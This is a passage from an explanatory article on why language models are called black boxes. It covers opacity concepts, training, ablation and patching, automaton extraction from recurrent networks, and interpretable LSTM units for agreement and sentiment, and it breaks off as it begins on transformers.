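# Why language models are called black boxes, from recurrent networks to GPT, and what has been found inside them

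## What "black box" means when every number can be read

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use one to write replies. They pick the next word or part of a word according to those probabilities, add it to the text and repeat. Since about 1990 researchers have built language models out of artificial neural networks. The first were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. Later came LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with better memory. Most language models since 2017 have used transformers, the design behind BERT and GPT.

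Language models consist of numbers and simple arithmetic. Anyone who has a copy of a model can print every number in it and repeat every multiplication it performs. But nobody can fully explain from these why the model wrote "are" instead of "is", so people call language models black boxes. The name fits rather badly, since a black box in engineering is a device whose inner workings are hidden. In Harvard University's *'A beautiful puzzle'*, an interview about models that process images, the researcher Thomas Fel prefers the term "glass box", because everything inside is visible even though nobody knows yet what it means.

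### From text to probabilities

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which in current models are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Some older models used whole words or single letters. The full list of tokens is called the model's vocabulary. GPT-style models predict the next token. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a good model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", because the subject is "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" is closer. BERT, which Google released in 2018, instead computes probabilities for a missing token from the words on both sides of it.

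The last step is much the same in all of them. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, write it as follows. For each word $w$ in the vocabulary $V$ the model computes a score $z_w$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w)}{\sum_{w' \in V} \exp(z_{w'})}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only three words, with scores of 3 for "are", 2 for "were" and 1 for "is". The exponentials of these scores are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 30.2, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

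The model computes the scores through a long chain of arithmetic that involves two kinds of number. A parameter, or weight, is a number that training fixes and that the model then multiplies by or adds every time it runs. An activation is a number that the model computes while processing a particular text, so it changes from text to text. The arithmetic runs in layers, each of which takes in a list of activations, called a vector, and puts out a new one. An entry in a layer's output is called a neuron if the layer computes it with its own nonlinear step, such as the one in the next example.

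### A neuron with three inputs

Take a neuron with weights 0.8, −0.3 and 0.4, and a fixed extra term (a bias, also a parameter) of −0.6. For some text its three inputs happen to be 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds everything up:

$$(0.8)(0.5) + (-0.3)(-1.0) + (0.4)(2.0) - 0.6 = 0.9$$

Then comes the nonlinear step. A common one replaces any negative result with zero and leaves positive results alone, so here the activation is 0.9. (Without some such step a stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum.)

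That is the complete computation, but knowing it isn't enough to work out what 0.9 means. If the inputs were a loan applicant's income, debts and years in work, a reader could at least begin to interpret the number. In a language model, the inputs to most neurons are the activations of other neurons, which have no names either. We also can't work out the inputs from the output, because 1.5, 0 and 0.75 give 0.9 too. Even the size of the number is partly arbitrary. If we double the neuron's weights and bias, its activation becomes 1.8, but the model's output stays exactly the same if we also halve the weights by which the next layer multiplies that activation.

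We can picture a vector as an arrow in a space with one axis per entry. The neuron's weighted sum then measures how far the input arrow extends along the direction (0.8, −0.3, 0.4). A direction doesn't have to line up with any single axis, so a property of the text, such as having a plural subject, could correspond to a mixture of many neurons rather than any single one.

Some directions at the very end of the model do have a known meaning. Jozefowicz and colleagues write each score as $z_w = h^\top e_w$, where $h$ is the final vector for the text so far and $e_w$ is a vector of parameters for the word $w$. The difference between the scores for "are" and "is" is therefore how far $h$ extends along $e_{\text{are}} - e_{\text{is}}$, multiplied by the length of that vector. In the example above the difference is 2, which makes "are" about 7.4 times as probable as "is". People can interpret this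 direction because the model's builders assigned a word to each score, but the builders assigned no meanings to the directions in the layers between input and output.

### Secrecy, size and the missing translation

People who call a model opaque may mean different things. In *How the machine thinks*, an article about classifiers such as spam filters and credit scoring, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. One comes from deliberate secrecy by companies or states, another from the audience's lack of technical training, and the third from machine-learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they operate.

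Developers often keep parts of their models secret. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on the capability index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 1 September 2026 were closed, meaning that outsiders could not download their weights. Without the weights, outsiders cannot examine the activations either. The next four models were open in that sense, but developers of open models usually release only the weights. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A company could end this kind of secrecy by publishing the missing files. A Swiss public consortium has released a model's weights, data and training code together, but this did not by itself explain what the weights do.

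A course in linear algebra can fix the opacity that comes from a reader's lack of training. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* describes an opacity that vexes even skilled and knowledgeable creators and users. This remaining opacity has two parts that are easy to confuse, the model's size and the lack of any known way to translate its numbers into concepts.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, offers terms to distinguish them. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The neuron above is easily simulatable, but its inputs have no names, so it is not decomposable. Even with named inputs, weights can be hard to interpret. Lipton points out that in a weighted sum that predicts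 flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or infancy.

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about a system. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. Someone who runs an open language model can record every activation for a given sentence, and so has a good deal of run transparency. The program that multiplies the matrices is also well understood. In Creel's example, one could trace the response of each of the thousands of neurons in an image classifier and still not know why it classified an image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. Creel concludes that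 functional transparency is missing, because we know the learning algorithm but not the algorithm the network has learned.

Creel also objects to simulation as a standard because following the path from one input to one output may reveal little about the rest of the system. A person who had checked all the arithmetic for "The keys to the cabinet" would still have no general rule to apply to the next sentence.

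### Why training leaves the solution without a description

In ordinary software, a programmer chooses the algorithm and writes it down. The builders of a neural network choose its architecture (how many layers, of what kind, with what connections) and its objective, which for a GPT-style model is to give the actual next token a high probability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

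Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how a model's parameters are set. Researchers don't know how to choose good values in advance, so they start with random ones. The model predicts the next word of a real text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. These steps repeat trillions of times.

One update to the small neuron shows how little the training procedure has to do with meaning. Suppose a higher activation would have made the correct word more probable. Calculus then gives the change for each weight as a small step size times that weight's input. With a step of 0.01, the weights go from 0.8, −0.3 and 0.4 to 0.805, −0.31 and 0.42, and the bias goes from −0.6 to −0.59. On the same inputs, the neuron now gives 0.9625. Grammar affected this calculation only by determining which word was correct.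 If the neuron responds to plural subjects after many such steps, it does so because responding to them lowered the error, and no line of the program or entry in any file records that it responds to them.

Theory cannot supply the missing description either. Lipton notes that for a linear model, one can prove that training reaches a unique solution. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and two training runs that start from different random values generally end with different weights. An explanation of one trained model therefore does not apply weight by weight to another that performs equally well.

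### How much of the difficulty is size

| Model | Year | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Elman's word-prediction network | 1990 | about 32,000 |
| LSTM of Jozefowicz and colleagues | 2016 | 1.04 billion |
| BERT, larger version | 2018 | 340 million |
| GPT-2, largest version | 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion |

The recurrent network in *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) had 31 input units, 150 hidden units, 150 context units (which hold the previous hidden activations) and 31 output units. Full connections make 31 × 150 + 150 × 150 + 150 × 31 = 31,800 weights, without biases. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers and activates 104 billion of them at a time, according to its model card. The company published the weights on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class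 Model*). Mistral also released the weights of a 1-trillion-parameter model in October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A person reading out one parameter per second would finish Elman's network in just under nine hours and Kimi K3 in about 89,000 years. Language models became too large to simulate by hand well before GPT-3.

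The small networks could not be understood just by reading their weights either. Elman's 1990 network had 31,800 weights, but he studied its activations to find out what it had learned. He ran the training text through it once more, saved the 150 hidden activations at each word, averaged them for each of the 29 words in the vocabulary, and looked at which averages were close together. When Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) called the internal vectors of LSTMs a black-box representation in *LSTMVis*, they were describing networks with millions of parameters, which are tiny by present standards.

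Another comparison comes close to holding size fixed. Jozefowicz and colleagues compare their LSTM with a 5-gram model, which predicts a word from statistics on the four words before it. The 5-gram model has 1.76 billion parameters, more than the LSTM's 1.04 billion, but predicts far worse. No one could work through all its parameters, but a reader can pick any one and say roughly what it stands for, which is how often a certain word followed certain others, with some smoothing for rare cases. In Lipton's terms, the 5-gram model is decomposable but not simulatable, the reverse of the three-input neuron.

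The LSTM's parameter count is a poor measure of how much there is to explain. About 820 million of its 1.04 billion parameters are in the last layer, which stores one vector for each of 793,471 words, so each vector there is already matched to a word. The obscure part of the network is the remaining fifth or so. Larger networks take much longer to interpret, and people can't do it unaided, but even the network with 32,000 weights needed interpretation.

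### Present, used, computed

The numbers come with no translation, so researchers have to use experiments to find out what they mean. A claim such as "the model keeps track of whether the subject is plural" can be about what information the activations contain, what information the model uses to produce its output, or what steps it takes to compute that output.

An invented example shows that a neuron can carry information the model doesn't use. Suppose two neurons, A and B, both have an activation of 3 after "The keys to the cabinet" and of 1 after "The key to the cabinet". Suppose also that the score for "are" minus the score for "is" equals 2A + 0B − 4. The difference is 2 after the plural subject, which favours "are", and −2 after the singular subject, which favours "is". Someone who only observes the activations will find that A and B indicate equally well whether the subject is singular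 or plural, but the model uses only A, because the weight on B is zero.

In this example, the formula shows which activation affects the output. In a real model, thousands of neurons and many layers may lie between an activation and the output, so researchers change the activation while the model runs and see whether the output changes. Setting an activation to zero is called ablation. Ablating B leaves the difference at 2, while ablating A changes it to −4, so the model now prefers "is". Ablation is crude because neither sentence produces an A of zero, and −4 is a stronger preference for "is" than the singular sentence gives. Patching avoids this by taking the replacement value from another text. Inserting A's value from the "key" sentence into the run on the "keys" sentence changes the difference to −2, exactly what the singular subject produces. Barez and colleagues likewise say of real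 models that a classifier that reads a property off the activations shows only that the property can be decoded, and that a claim about cause requires an intervention.

If ablating an activation changes the output, that is good evidence that the model uses it, but no change is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Suppose the output depends only on the larger of two activations, A and B, and both are 3. Ablating A alone changes nothing, because B is still 3. Real networks behave like this often enough to cause problems. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found models with many separate groups of components doing the same job, and also "self-repair", in which other components take over the function of one that an experimenter has switched off. Even when there is strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, researchers can sometimes change the model's information about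 that concept by editing a different place.

Successful patching also doesn't show how the model carries out the computation. A might respond to the grammatical subject, to the first noun in the sentence, or to an "s" at the end of the second word, and all three hypotheses fit the two sentences about the cabinet. "The children near the cabinet" would test the spelling hypothesis, and "Near the keys, the cabinet" would separate the subject from the first noun. Someone would then have to trace back through the neurons that feed A to find out how they produce its value. Barez and colleagues therefore treat showing that an intervention changes a behaviour as a much weaker claim than precisely identifying the mechanism behind it.

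## Recurrent networks and LSTMs: extracted automata and a few readable cells, 1990 to 2019

The running summary that a recurrent network keeps of a text is a single vector, the hidden state, which it updates at every word or character. In the simplest design, often called an Elman network, the hidden state after step $t$ is

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The vector $x_t$ represents the current word, and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state after the previous word. $W$ and $U$ are grids of weights (matrices), $b$ is a list of biases, and the function tanh maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1. Elman's networks used a similar function that runs from 0 to 1. The same $W$, $U$ and $b$ apply at every step, and the network computes its scores for the next word from $h_t$ alone.

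So anything the network is going to use about the earlier text has to be in $h_t$. After "The keys to the cabinet", that vector must somehow contain the fact that the subject is plural, or the network can't favour "are". The vector also has the same length after five words as after five hundred. Writing out three steps shows what happens to the first word:

$$h_3 = \tanh(W x_3 + U \tanh(W x_2 + U \tanh(W x_1 + U h_0 + b) + b) + b)$$

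By the third step, the first word's contribution has passed through $U$ twice, and each pass mixes all the entries together, so no part of $h_3$ belongs to the first word alone. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), Elman compares the network to a combination lock. Dialing the numbers opens the lock, but the lock does not store them as numbers.

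### Clusters and trajectories

A vector like this can't be taken apart word by word, but researchers can compare it with others. In 1990, Elman took the average vector for each word and used a clustering program to join the nearest averages, then the nearest groups, into a tree. One main branch held the verbs and the other the nouns. The verbs divided further by whether they take a direct object, and the nouns into living and non-living things, with smaller groups for humans, animals, food and breakable objects. Nothing in the input marked these categories, because each word was a vector with a single 1 in its own position, so the network could only have learned them from word order.

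Elman then replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", in a new set of sentences and ran the network without further training. The average hidden state for "zog" was close to where the average for "man" had been. The network had never learned any weights for "zog", so the resemblance must have come from the words around it. Elman reports a broader warning from Tony Plate that words of one category could have similar averages even in an untrained network, because hidden states depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of one category tend to follow the same words. The remedy is to cluster individual occurrences instead of averages.

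The sentences in Elman's 1990 paper had only two or three words each. For his 1991 paper, Elman trained a network with 70 hidden units on an artificial language with 23 vocabulary items and relative clauses that could be nested. The network failed to learn when it was trained on the full mixture of sentences from the start, but it succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones in stages to 75%. After "boys who mary chases", the trained network predicted a plural verb, which agreed with "boys" rather than the nearer noun, "mary".

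Elman used principal component analysis to find where the network stored the number of the subject. The method finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. He compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", which the network had not seen in training. Along the second component, the paths of the network's internal state separated at the first noun, stayed apart through the identical relative clause, and came together after the main verb, as expected of a memory for number, since the number no longer matters to the grammar after that verb. The first and eleventh components together showed how deeply a clause was embedded, though this representation of depth became unreliable after about three levels.

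The paths show that the subject's number was present along the second component, and the predictions show that the network used number. Elman didn't test whether the network used the number information in that component by moving the hidden state along it to see if the predicted verb changed, and researchers didn't make that connection until 2019.

### Turning a network into an automaton

Other researchers wanted the complete rule that a network follows. They worked with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a precise rule. For the simpler languages, that rule can be a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states. It starts in one state, moves to the next state given by a table each time it reads a symbol, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in.

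An automaton that accepts strings with an even number of 1s needs just two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". A recurrent network with two hidden units, $a$ and $b$, can do the same job. Suppose its weights are such that

$$a_t = \tanh(5a_{t-1} - 5b_{t-1} + 10x_t - 5)$$
$$b_t = \tanh(5a_{t-1} - 5b_{t-1} + 10x_t - 15)$$

where $x_t$ is the symbol, 0 or 1, and both units start at −1. If the first symbol is 1, the sum for $a$ is −5 + 5 + 10 − 5 = 5, and tanh(5) is 0.9999. The sum for $b$ is −5, which gives −0.9999. Continuing in this way, and rounding to the nearest whole number, we find that the network only ever visits three places:

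| Hidden state $(a, b)$ | Number of 1s so far | After reading 0 | After reading 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | even | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | odd | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | even | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

Only the difference $a - b$ separates odd from even. Unit $a$ is positive in the odd state but also in one of the even states, and $b$ is negative in both the odd state and an even one. Two hidden states represent "even", and they differ in whether the network has just read a 1, which doesn't affect the answer. Their rows have the same answer and the same next states, so we can merge them and get back the two-state automaton.

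Trained networks also make such needless distinctions. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained an Elman network on strings from a small automaton until it recognised them perfectly. Its hidden states formed clusters that matched the automaton's states, but each cluster was divided further by the path the network had taken to reach it.

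Giles, Miller and colleagues (1991) showed that researchers could extract a grammar, even one they did not already know, both during training and after it. The best-known procedure comes from Omlin and Giles (1996), *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*. It cuts the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals, which divides the space of hidden states into boxes. Starting from the box that holds the initial state, it feeds the network each possible symbol, records which box the new hidden state falls into, and repeats this from each new box until no more turn up. The boxes become the automaton's states. On the network above, with each axis cut at zero, this produces exactly the table.

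These early studies mostly used second-order networks, which multiply the entries of the hidden state by those of the input instead of adding them. Each symbol effectively has its own weight matrix, much as it has its own column in an automaton's table. Wang, Zhang and colleagues were still evaluating extraction on second-order networks in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017). They named credit scoring and medical diagnosis as fields that may need such rules before a model can be used.

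The method produces too many boxes when the network is large. Omlin and Giles demonstrated it on networks with 8 hidden values, which gives 256 boxes if each range is cut in two. With 50 hidden values there are $2^{50}$, about a million billion. Researchers could instead group the hidden states into clusters, but they had to choose the number of clusters in advance, and if it was too small, the automaton would merge states that the network kept separate.

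### Asking the network questions

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extracted automata without fixing the division in advance. They used L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, in which a learner works out an unknown automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular string is in the language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole automaton, and the teacher must either accept it or supply a string that the automaton classifies incorrectly.

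If the teacher were the network that checks for an even number of 1s, the learner would find that it accepts the empty string and rejects "1", so the automaton needs at least two states. "0" and "11" would get the same answer as the empty string, and "10" the same answer as "1". The learner could then fill in a two-state table and propose it.

Running the network answers a membership query, but equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues approximated them by comparing the learner's automaton with a second one, built from a rough division of the network's hidden-state space. Whenever the two automata classify a string differently, the program runs the network on it. If the network's answer differs from that of the learner's automaton, the string is a counterexample and the learner revises its table. Otherwise the division was too coarse,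 and the program splits one region into two. So every state in the final automaton is there because some actual input required it. This doesn't guarantee that the automaton matches the network, because the two automata may classify every string the same way and both be wrong about the network.

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on small languages. They trained networks with GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM) on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of test languages whose strings are made of 0s and 1s. One contains the strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The method recovered the correct automaton for all seven in under two seconds each. In a further 54 experiments on randomly generated languages, using networks with up to 500 hidden values per layer, it recovered the exact target 36 times. On such networks, cutting each axis in two,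 as Omlin and Giles had done, often produced automata with over 60,000 states and didn't finish within 1,000 seconds.

Extraction also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the extraction program found that the LSTM also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. A program that tried random strings for 400 seconds found no new errors.

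### Why automata did not scale to natural language

The email network also shows how the method fails. After 178 seconds the learner proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random, and it ran out of time on the next revision. In an extended version of the paper, Weiss and colleagues found the same pattern in LSTMs that had only partly learned languages defined by ten-state automata. Raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds enlarged the average extracted automaton from 116 to 810 states but raised its agreement with the network only from about 85% to 90%. If a network has not learned a simple rule, there may be no small automaton that describes it, and one with 810 states is too large to explain much.

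Natural language makes each of these difficulties worse. The procedures try every symbol from every state, which is manageable with 38 characters but not with the 793,471-word vocabulary of the LSTM built by Jozefowicz and colleagues. Nested structure is also a problem, because no finite automaton can handle unlimited depth. On balanced brackets, each counterexample taught the learner one more level of nesting, and every further level would have needed new states.

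A language model also produces probabilities instead of a yes or no. Two beginnings of a text can share an automaton state only if they lead to the same answer for every possible continuation. In the even-or-odd language, half of all strings can share one state, but in English, even "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cupboard" lead to slightly different probabilities for what follows. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, changed L\* to compare conditional probabilities and treat nearly equal ones as the same. This makes extraction from language models possible, but someone still has to choose the tolerance, and a large one merges contexts that the model distinguishes.

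### What the gates of an LSTM do

Meanwhile, the networks had changed. Training adjusts a recurrent network by tracing the error signal back through earlier steps, and each step multiplies the signal by a factor. If the factor is typically 0.9, about half a percent of the signal is left after 50 steps, so the network hardly learns from words that far back. If the factor is above 1, the signal grows out of control.

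Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to deal with the shrinking signal. It has a second vector, $c_t$, whose entries are called memory cells. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, use a version that, with separate symbols for each set of weights, computes the following:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
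$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes each entry into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each cell's old value is kept (despite the gate's name, a value of 1 means the cell keeps everything). The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate value $g_t$ is added to the cell, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell's content passes into the hidden state. While a cell's forget gate is at 1 and its input gate is at 0, the cell keeps its value exactly, and the training signal can travel back through the cell without shrinking.

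This design makes the network easier to inspect. In a simple recurrent network, the matrix $U$ mixes all the entries at every step. In an LSTM, a memory cell's old value returns to the same cell, multiplied only by that cell's forget gate, so a single cell can hold one piece of information through a long stretch of text.

### Cells for lines, quotations and brackets

Karpathy and colleagues looked for readable cells in LSTMs that predict the next character. They trained one set of models on *War and Peace* and another on the Linux kernel's source code. To look for patterns, they ran text through the models and coloured each character by the value of one cell at that point.

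One cell followed the position in the line. It started each line with a high value, which fell a little with every character until the next line break. Such a counter needs very little machinery. If the gates reset a cell to 1 at a line break and its forget gate then stays at 0.98, the cell will hold 0.49 after 35 characters and 0.24 after 70, roughly where the lines in this copy of *War and Peace* ended. (These figures illustrate the idea. Karpathy and colleagues didn't publish the cell's gate values.)

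Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments in the code, or inside the brackets after an "if", and one cell's activation increased as the code was indented further. Where the same mark opens and closes a quotation, a quotation cell has to track whether the number of marks so far is odd (inside a quotation) or even (outside), which is the even-or-odd problem again. One such cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training had traced errors back over only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell developed on shorter quotations and then generalized to longer ones.

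They supported these pictures by comparing the LSTM's predictions with those of a 20-gram model, which sees only the previous 20 characters. The LSTM was clearly better at predicting line breaks in the novel and also better at closing braces in the code. When the opening brace was at most 20 characters back, the LSTM had only a slight advantage. The advantage grew as the distance increased to about 60 characters, then slowly declined.

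So the model must have information about line length somewhere. Karpathy and colleagues never switched off the cell in the picture to see whether the predicted line breaks moved, so the information could have come from another cell or a combination of many. In that case, the cell in the picture would be like neuron B in the earlier example, and the other cell or cells would be like neuron A.

Karpathy and colleagues picked these cells out by eye, so it is also hard to say how typical they are. Their figure includes one cell with no evident pattern as typical of a large portion of the cells, but the paper doesn't say what share was readable. Their error analysis suggests that the readable cells covered a rather small part of what the network had learned. They counted an error whenever a model gave the correct character a probability below 0.5. Their best LSTM made about 44,000 fewer errors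 than one with a twenty-sixth of its parameters. A model using no more than nine previous characters could have avoided about 36,000 of the errors it eliminated. The larger network's advantage was mostly in completing short, common sequences, and cells that track quotations and line lengths don't explain that advantage.

Some measurements can cover every cell. Karpathy and colleagues recorded how often each gate was nearly open or nearly closed and found several cells whose forget gates were almost always above 0.9. Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, took cells out of trained LSTMs one at a time, fed each a sudden jump or a smooth wave, and measured how fast and how strongly it responded. The responses sort the cells into quick and slow ones without anyone having to guess what to look for. But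 speed doesn't show whether a slow cell is tracking a quotation, a plural subject or something nobody has a name for.

### Two units for singular and plural

Researchers went beyond pictures by testing LSTMs on subject-verb agreement, where each test sentence has a known right answer. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg trained a small LSTM on Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the upcoming verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong less than 1% of the time overall, but in most sentences the nearest noun gives the right answer. Errors became more common when nouns of the opposite number stood between the subject and verb, as "cabinet" does in "The keys to the cabinet are", and reached about 18% with four such nouns. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did much worse, and Linzen and colleagues concluded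 that next-word prediction was not enough to learn this kind of grammar.

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Colorless Green Recurrent Networks Dream Hierarchically*. They trained larger, more carefully tuned LSTMs to predict the next word in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. They also tested the networks on nonsense sentences, made by replacing the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical type. A network that had only memorised which nouns go with which verbs would fail on these. The English network chose the right verb form in 81% of the original sentences and 74% of the nonsense ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The other three networks scored higher on both. In Italian, people did only slightly better than the network on the nonsense sentences.

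Both studies were about behaviour. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind it. They took the English network from Gulordava and colleagues, which has two layers of 650 units each, and ablated the 1,300 units one at a time. After each ablation they tested the network on sentences in which a second noun came between the subject and the verb. Only two units, when removed alone, cut accuracy on these sentences by more than ten percentage points, one when the subject was singular and the other when it was plural. The network did well without them when the subject and verb were close together.

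In the singular unit, the input gate opens at a singular subject and the cell stores a value. The forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate near 0 while the network reads the second noun, so that noun doesn't overwrite the value. The unit's output weights favour singular verb forms. Lakretz and colleagues also found a unit that tracked sentence structure, staying active from the subject until the main verb. Its strongest connections included those to the gates of the two number units, which would let it control when they keep or discard their stored values.

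This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the line-length cell because it includes an intervention, a route from input to output and a plausible controller, but it is still incomplete. Small classifiers trained on the activations showed that other units also carried information about grammatical number, but lost it when another noun appeared. Many units therefore handled agreement over short distances, and removing any one of them made little difference, so removing units one at a time could not show how the network handled this most common case. The ablations also did not show how the structure-following unit recognised a subject.

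### Sentiment in one unit and along a line

A similar result had turned up in 2017, apparently by accident. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They gave the network no labels showing which reviews were favourable. When they trained a simple classifier to predict sentiment from its hidden states, the classifier put most of its weight on one unit. They then classified IMDB film reviews using only this unit, calling a review positive if the unit's final value was above a threshold. This was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that could use all 4,096 units.

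The accuracy shows that the unit contained almost all the information a simple classifier could extract about whether a review was positive, though the other 4,095 units may also have contained that information. Radford and colleagues also held the unit at a high or a low value while the network generated new reviews, and the reviews came out favourable or unfavourable accordingly. So the network does use the unit when it generates text. How the network gets from the letters of "disappointing" to a lower value for the unit remained unexplained.

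Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) explained how a network can add up sentiment, in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. Their networks were easier to study because they read whole words and only had to classify reviews as positive or negative. The researchers treated the hidden state as a moving point and searched for places where it would stay almost still if no further words came in. Close to such a place, $h^*$, the network's update is approximately linear:

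$$h_t - h^* \approx J (h_{t-1} - h^*) + K x_t$$

The matrices $J$ and $K$ describe how the next hidden state responds to small changes in the old one and in the input. How long a word's effect lasts along a given direction depends on $J$. If $J$ multiplies distances along that direction by 0.9 at each step, the effect shrinks to 0.003% of its size after 100 more words, while a factor of 0.999 leaves 90% of it.

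Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the near-stable points lay roughly along a line. At each point, the factor was close to 1 in the direction of the line and smaller in most other directions. A positive word such as "great" pushes the hidden state one way along the line, a negative word pushes it the other way, and a neutral word hardly moves it. Disturbances in other directions die out, so the hidden state returns to the line but keeps its position on it. That position is a running total of the evidence, and the network uses that total to classify the review at the end. The researchers found the same pattern in simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs.

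This explanation covers the whole hidden state instead of one selected unit, and it describes a mechanism that researchers can write down and check. The line need not follow the axis of any single unit, so someone inspecting the units one by one could easily miss it. But a running total ignores word order, so it gives "not bad, just good" and "not good, just bad" the same score. Any handling of negation must therefore come from something beyond the line.

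### What stayed unread

The interpretable units of this period track properties that can each be summed up in one number and that stay relevant over many words, such as position in a line, being inside a quotation, a plural subject or a favourable opinion. An LSTM can give such a property its own memory cell, and a researcher can think of the property in advance and check for it. Much of the information a language model needs can't be captured in a single number. Predicting the next word after "Napoleon crossed the", for example, takes facts about people, rivers and borders, and nobody found out where these networks stored them. For most of the 1,300 units in the English network of Lakretz and colleagues, removing the unit alone had little effect on the agreement tests, and the unit's function remained largely unknown.

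Researchers fully explained networks with small tasks, such as accepting a string or judging a review, but no one did the same for a network that predicts ordinary text. Barez and colleagues still see a resemblance between automaton extraction and the search for circuits in current models, because in both, researchers try to write down the procedure a network follows instead of listing what its activations contain.

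Karpathy and colleagues had also noticed that if their LSTM failed to predict the letters of "Mary" the first time the name appeared in a passage, it almost always failed in nearly the same way the second time, even a few words later. The design gave the network no easy way to copy from earlier text, because it kept only its current state.

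## BERT and the reading of attention maps, 2017 to 2020

Attention lets a network draw on earlier text directly, which the LSTM could not do. The network keeps the vectors for all the words and takes a weighted average of them to get information from elsewhere in the text. Researchers first added attention to recurrent networks. Then *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a translation model with no recurrent part. BERT and GPT both reuse its components.

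### Embeddings, layers and the residual stream

A transformer first looks up a vector for each token in a table of parameters. This vector, the token's embedding, had 512 entries in the original model. Attention by itself ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same three vectors in a different order. To prevent this, the model adds to each embedding a second vector that depends only on the token's position.

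The sum is the starting point of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, Barez and colleagues write layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$
$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

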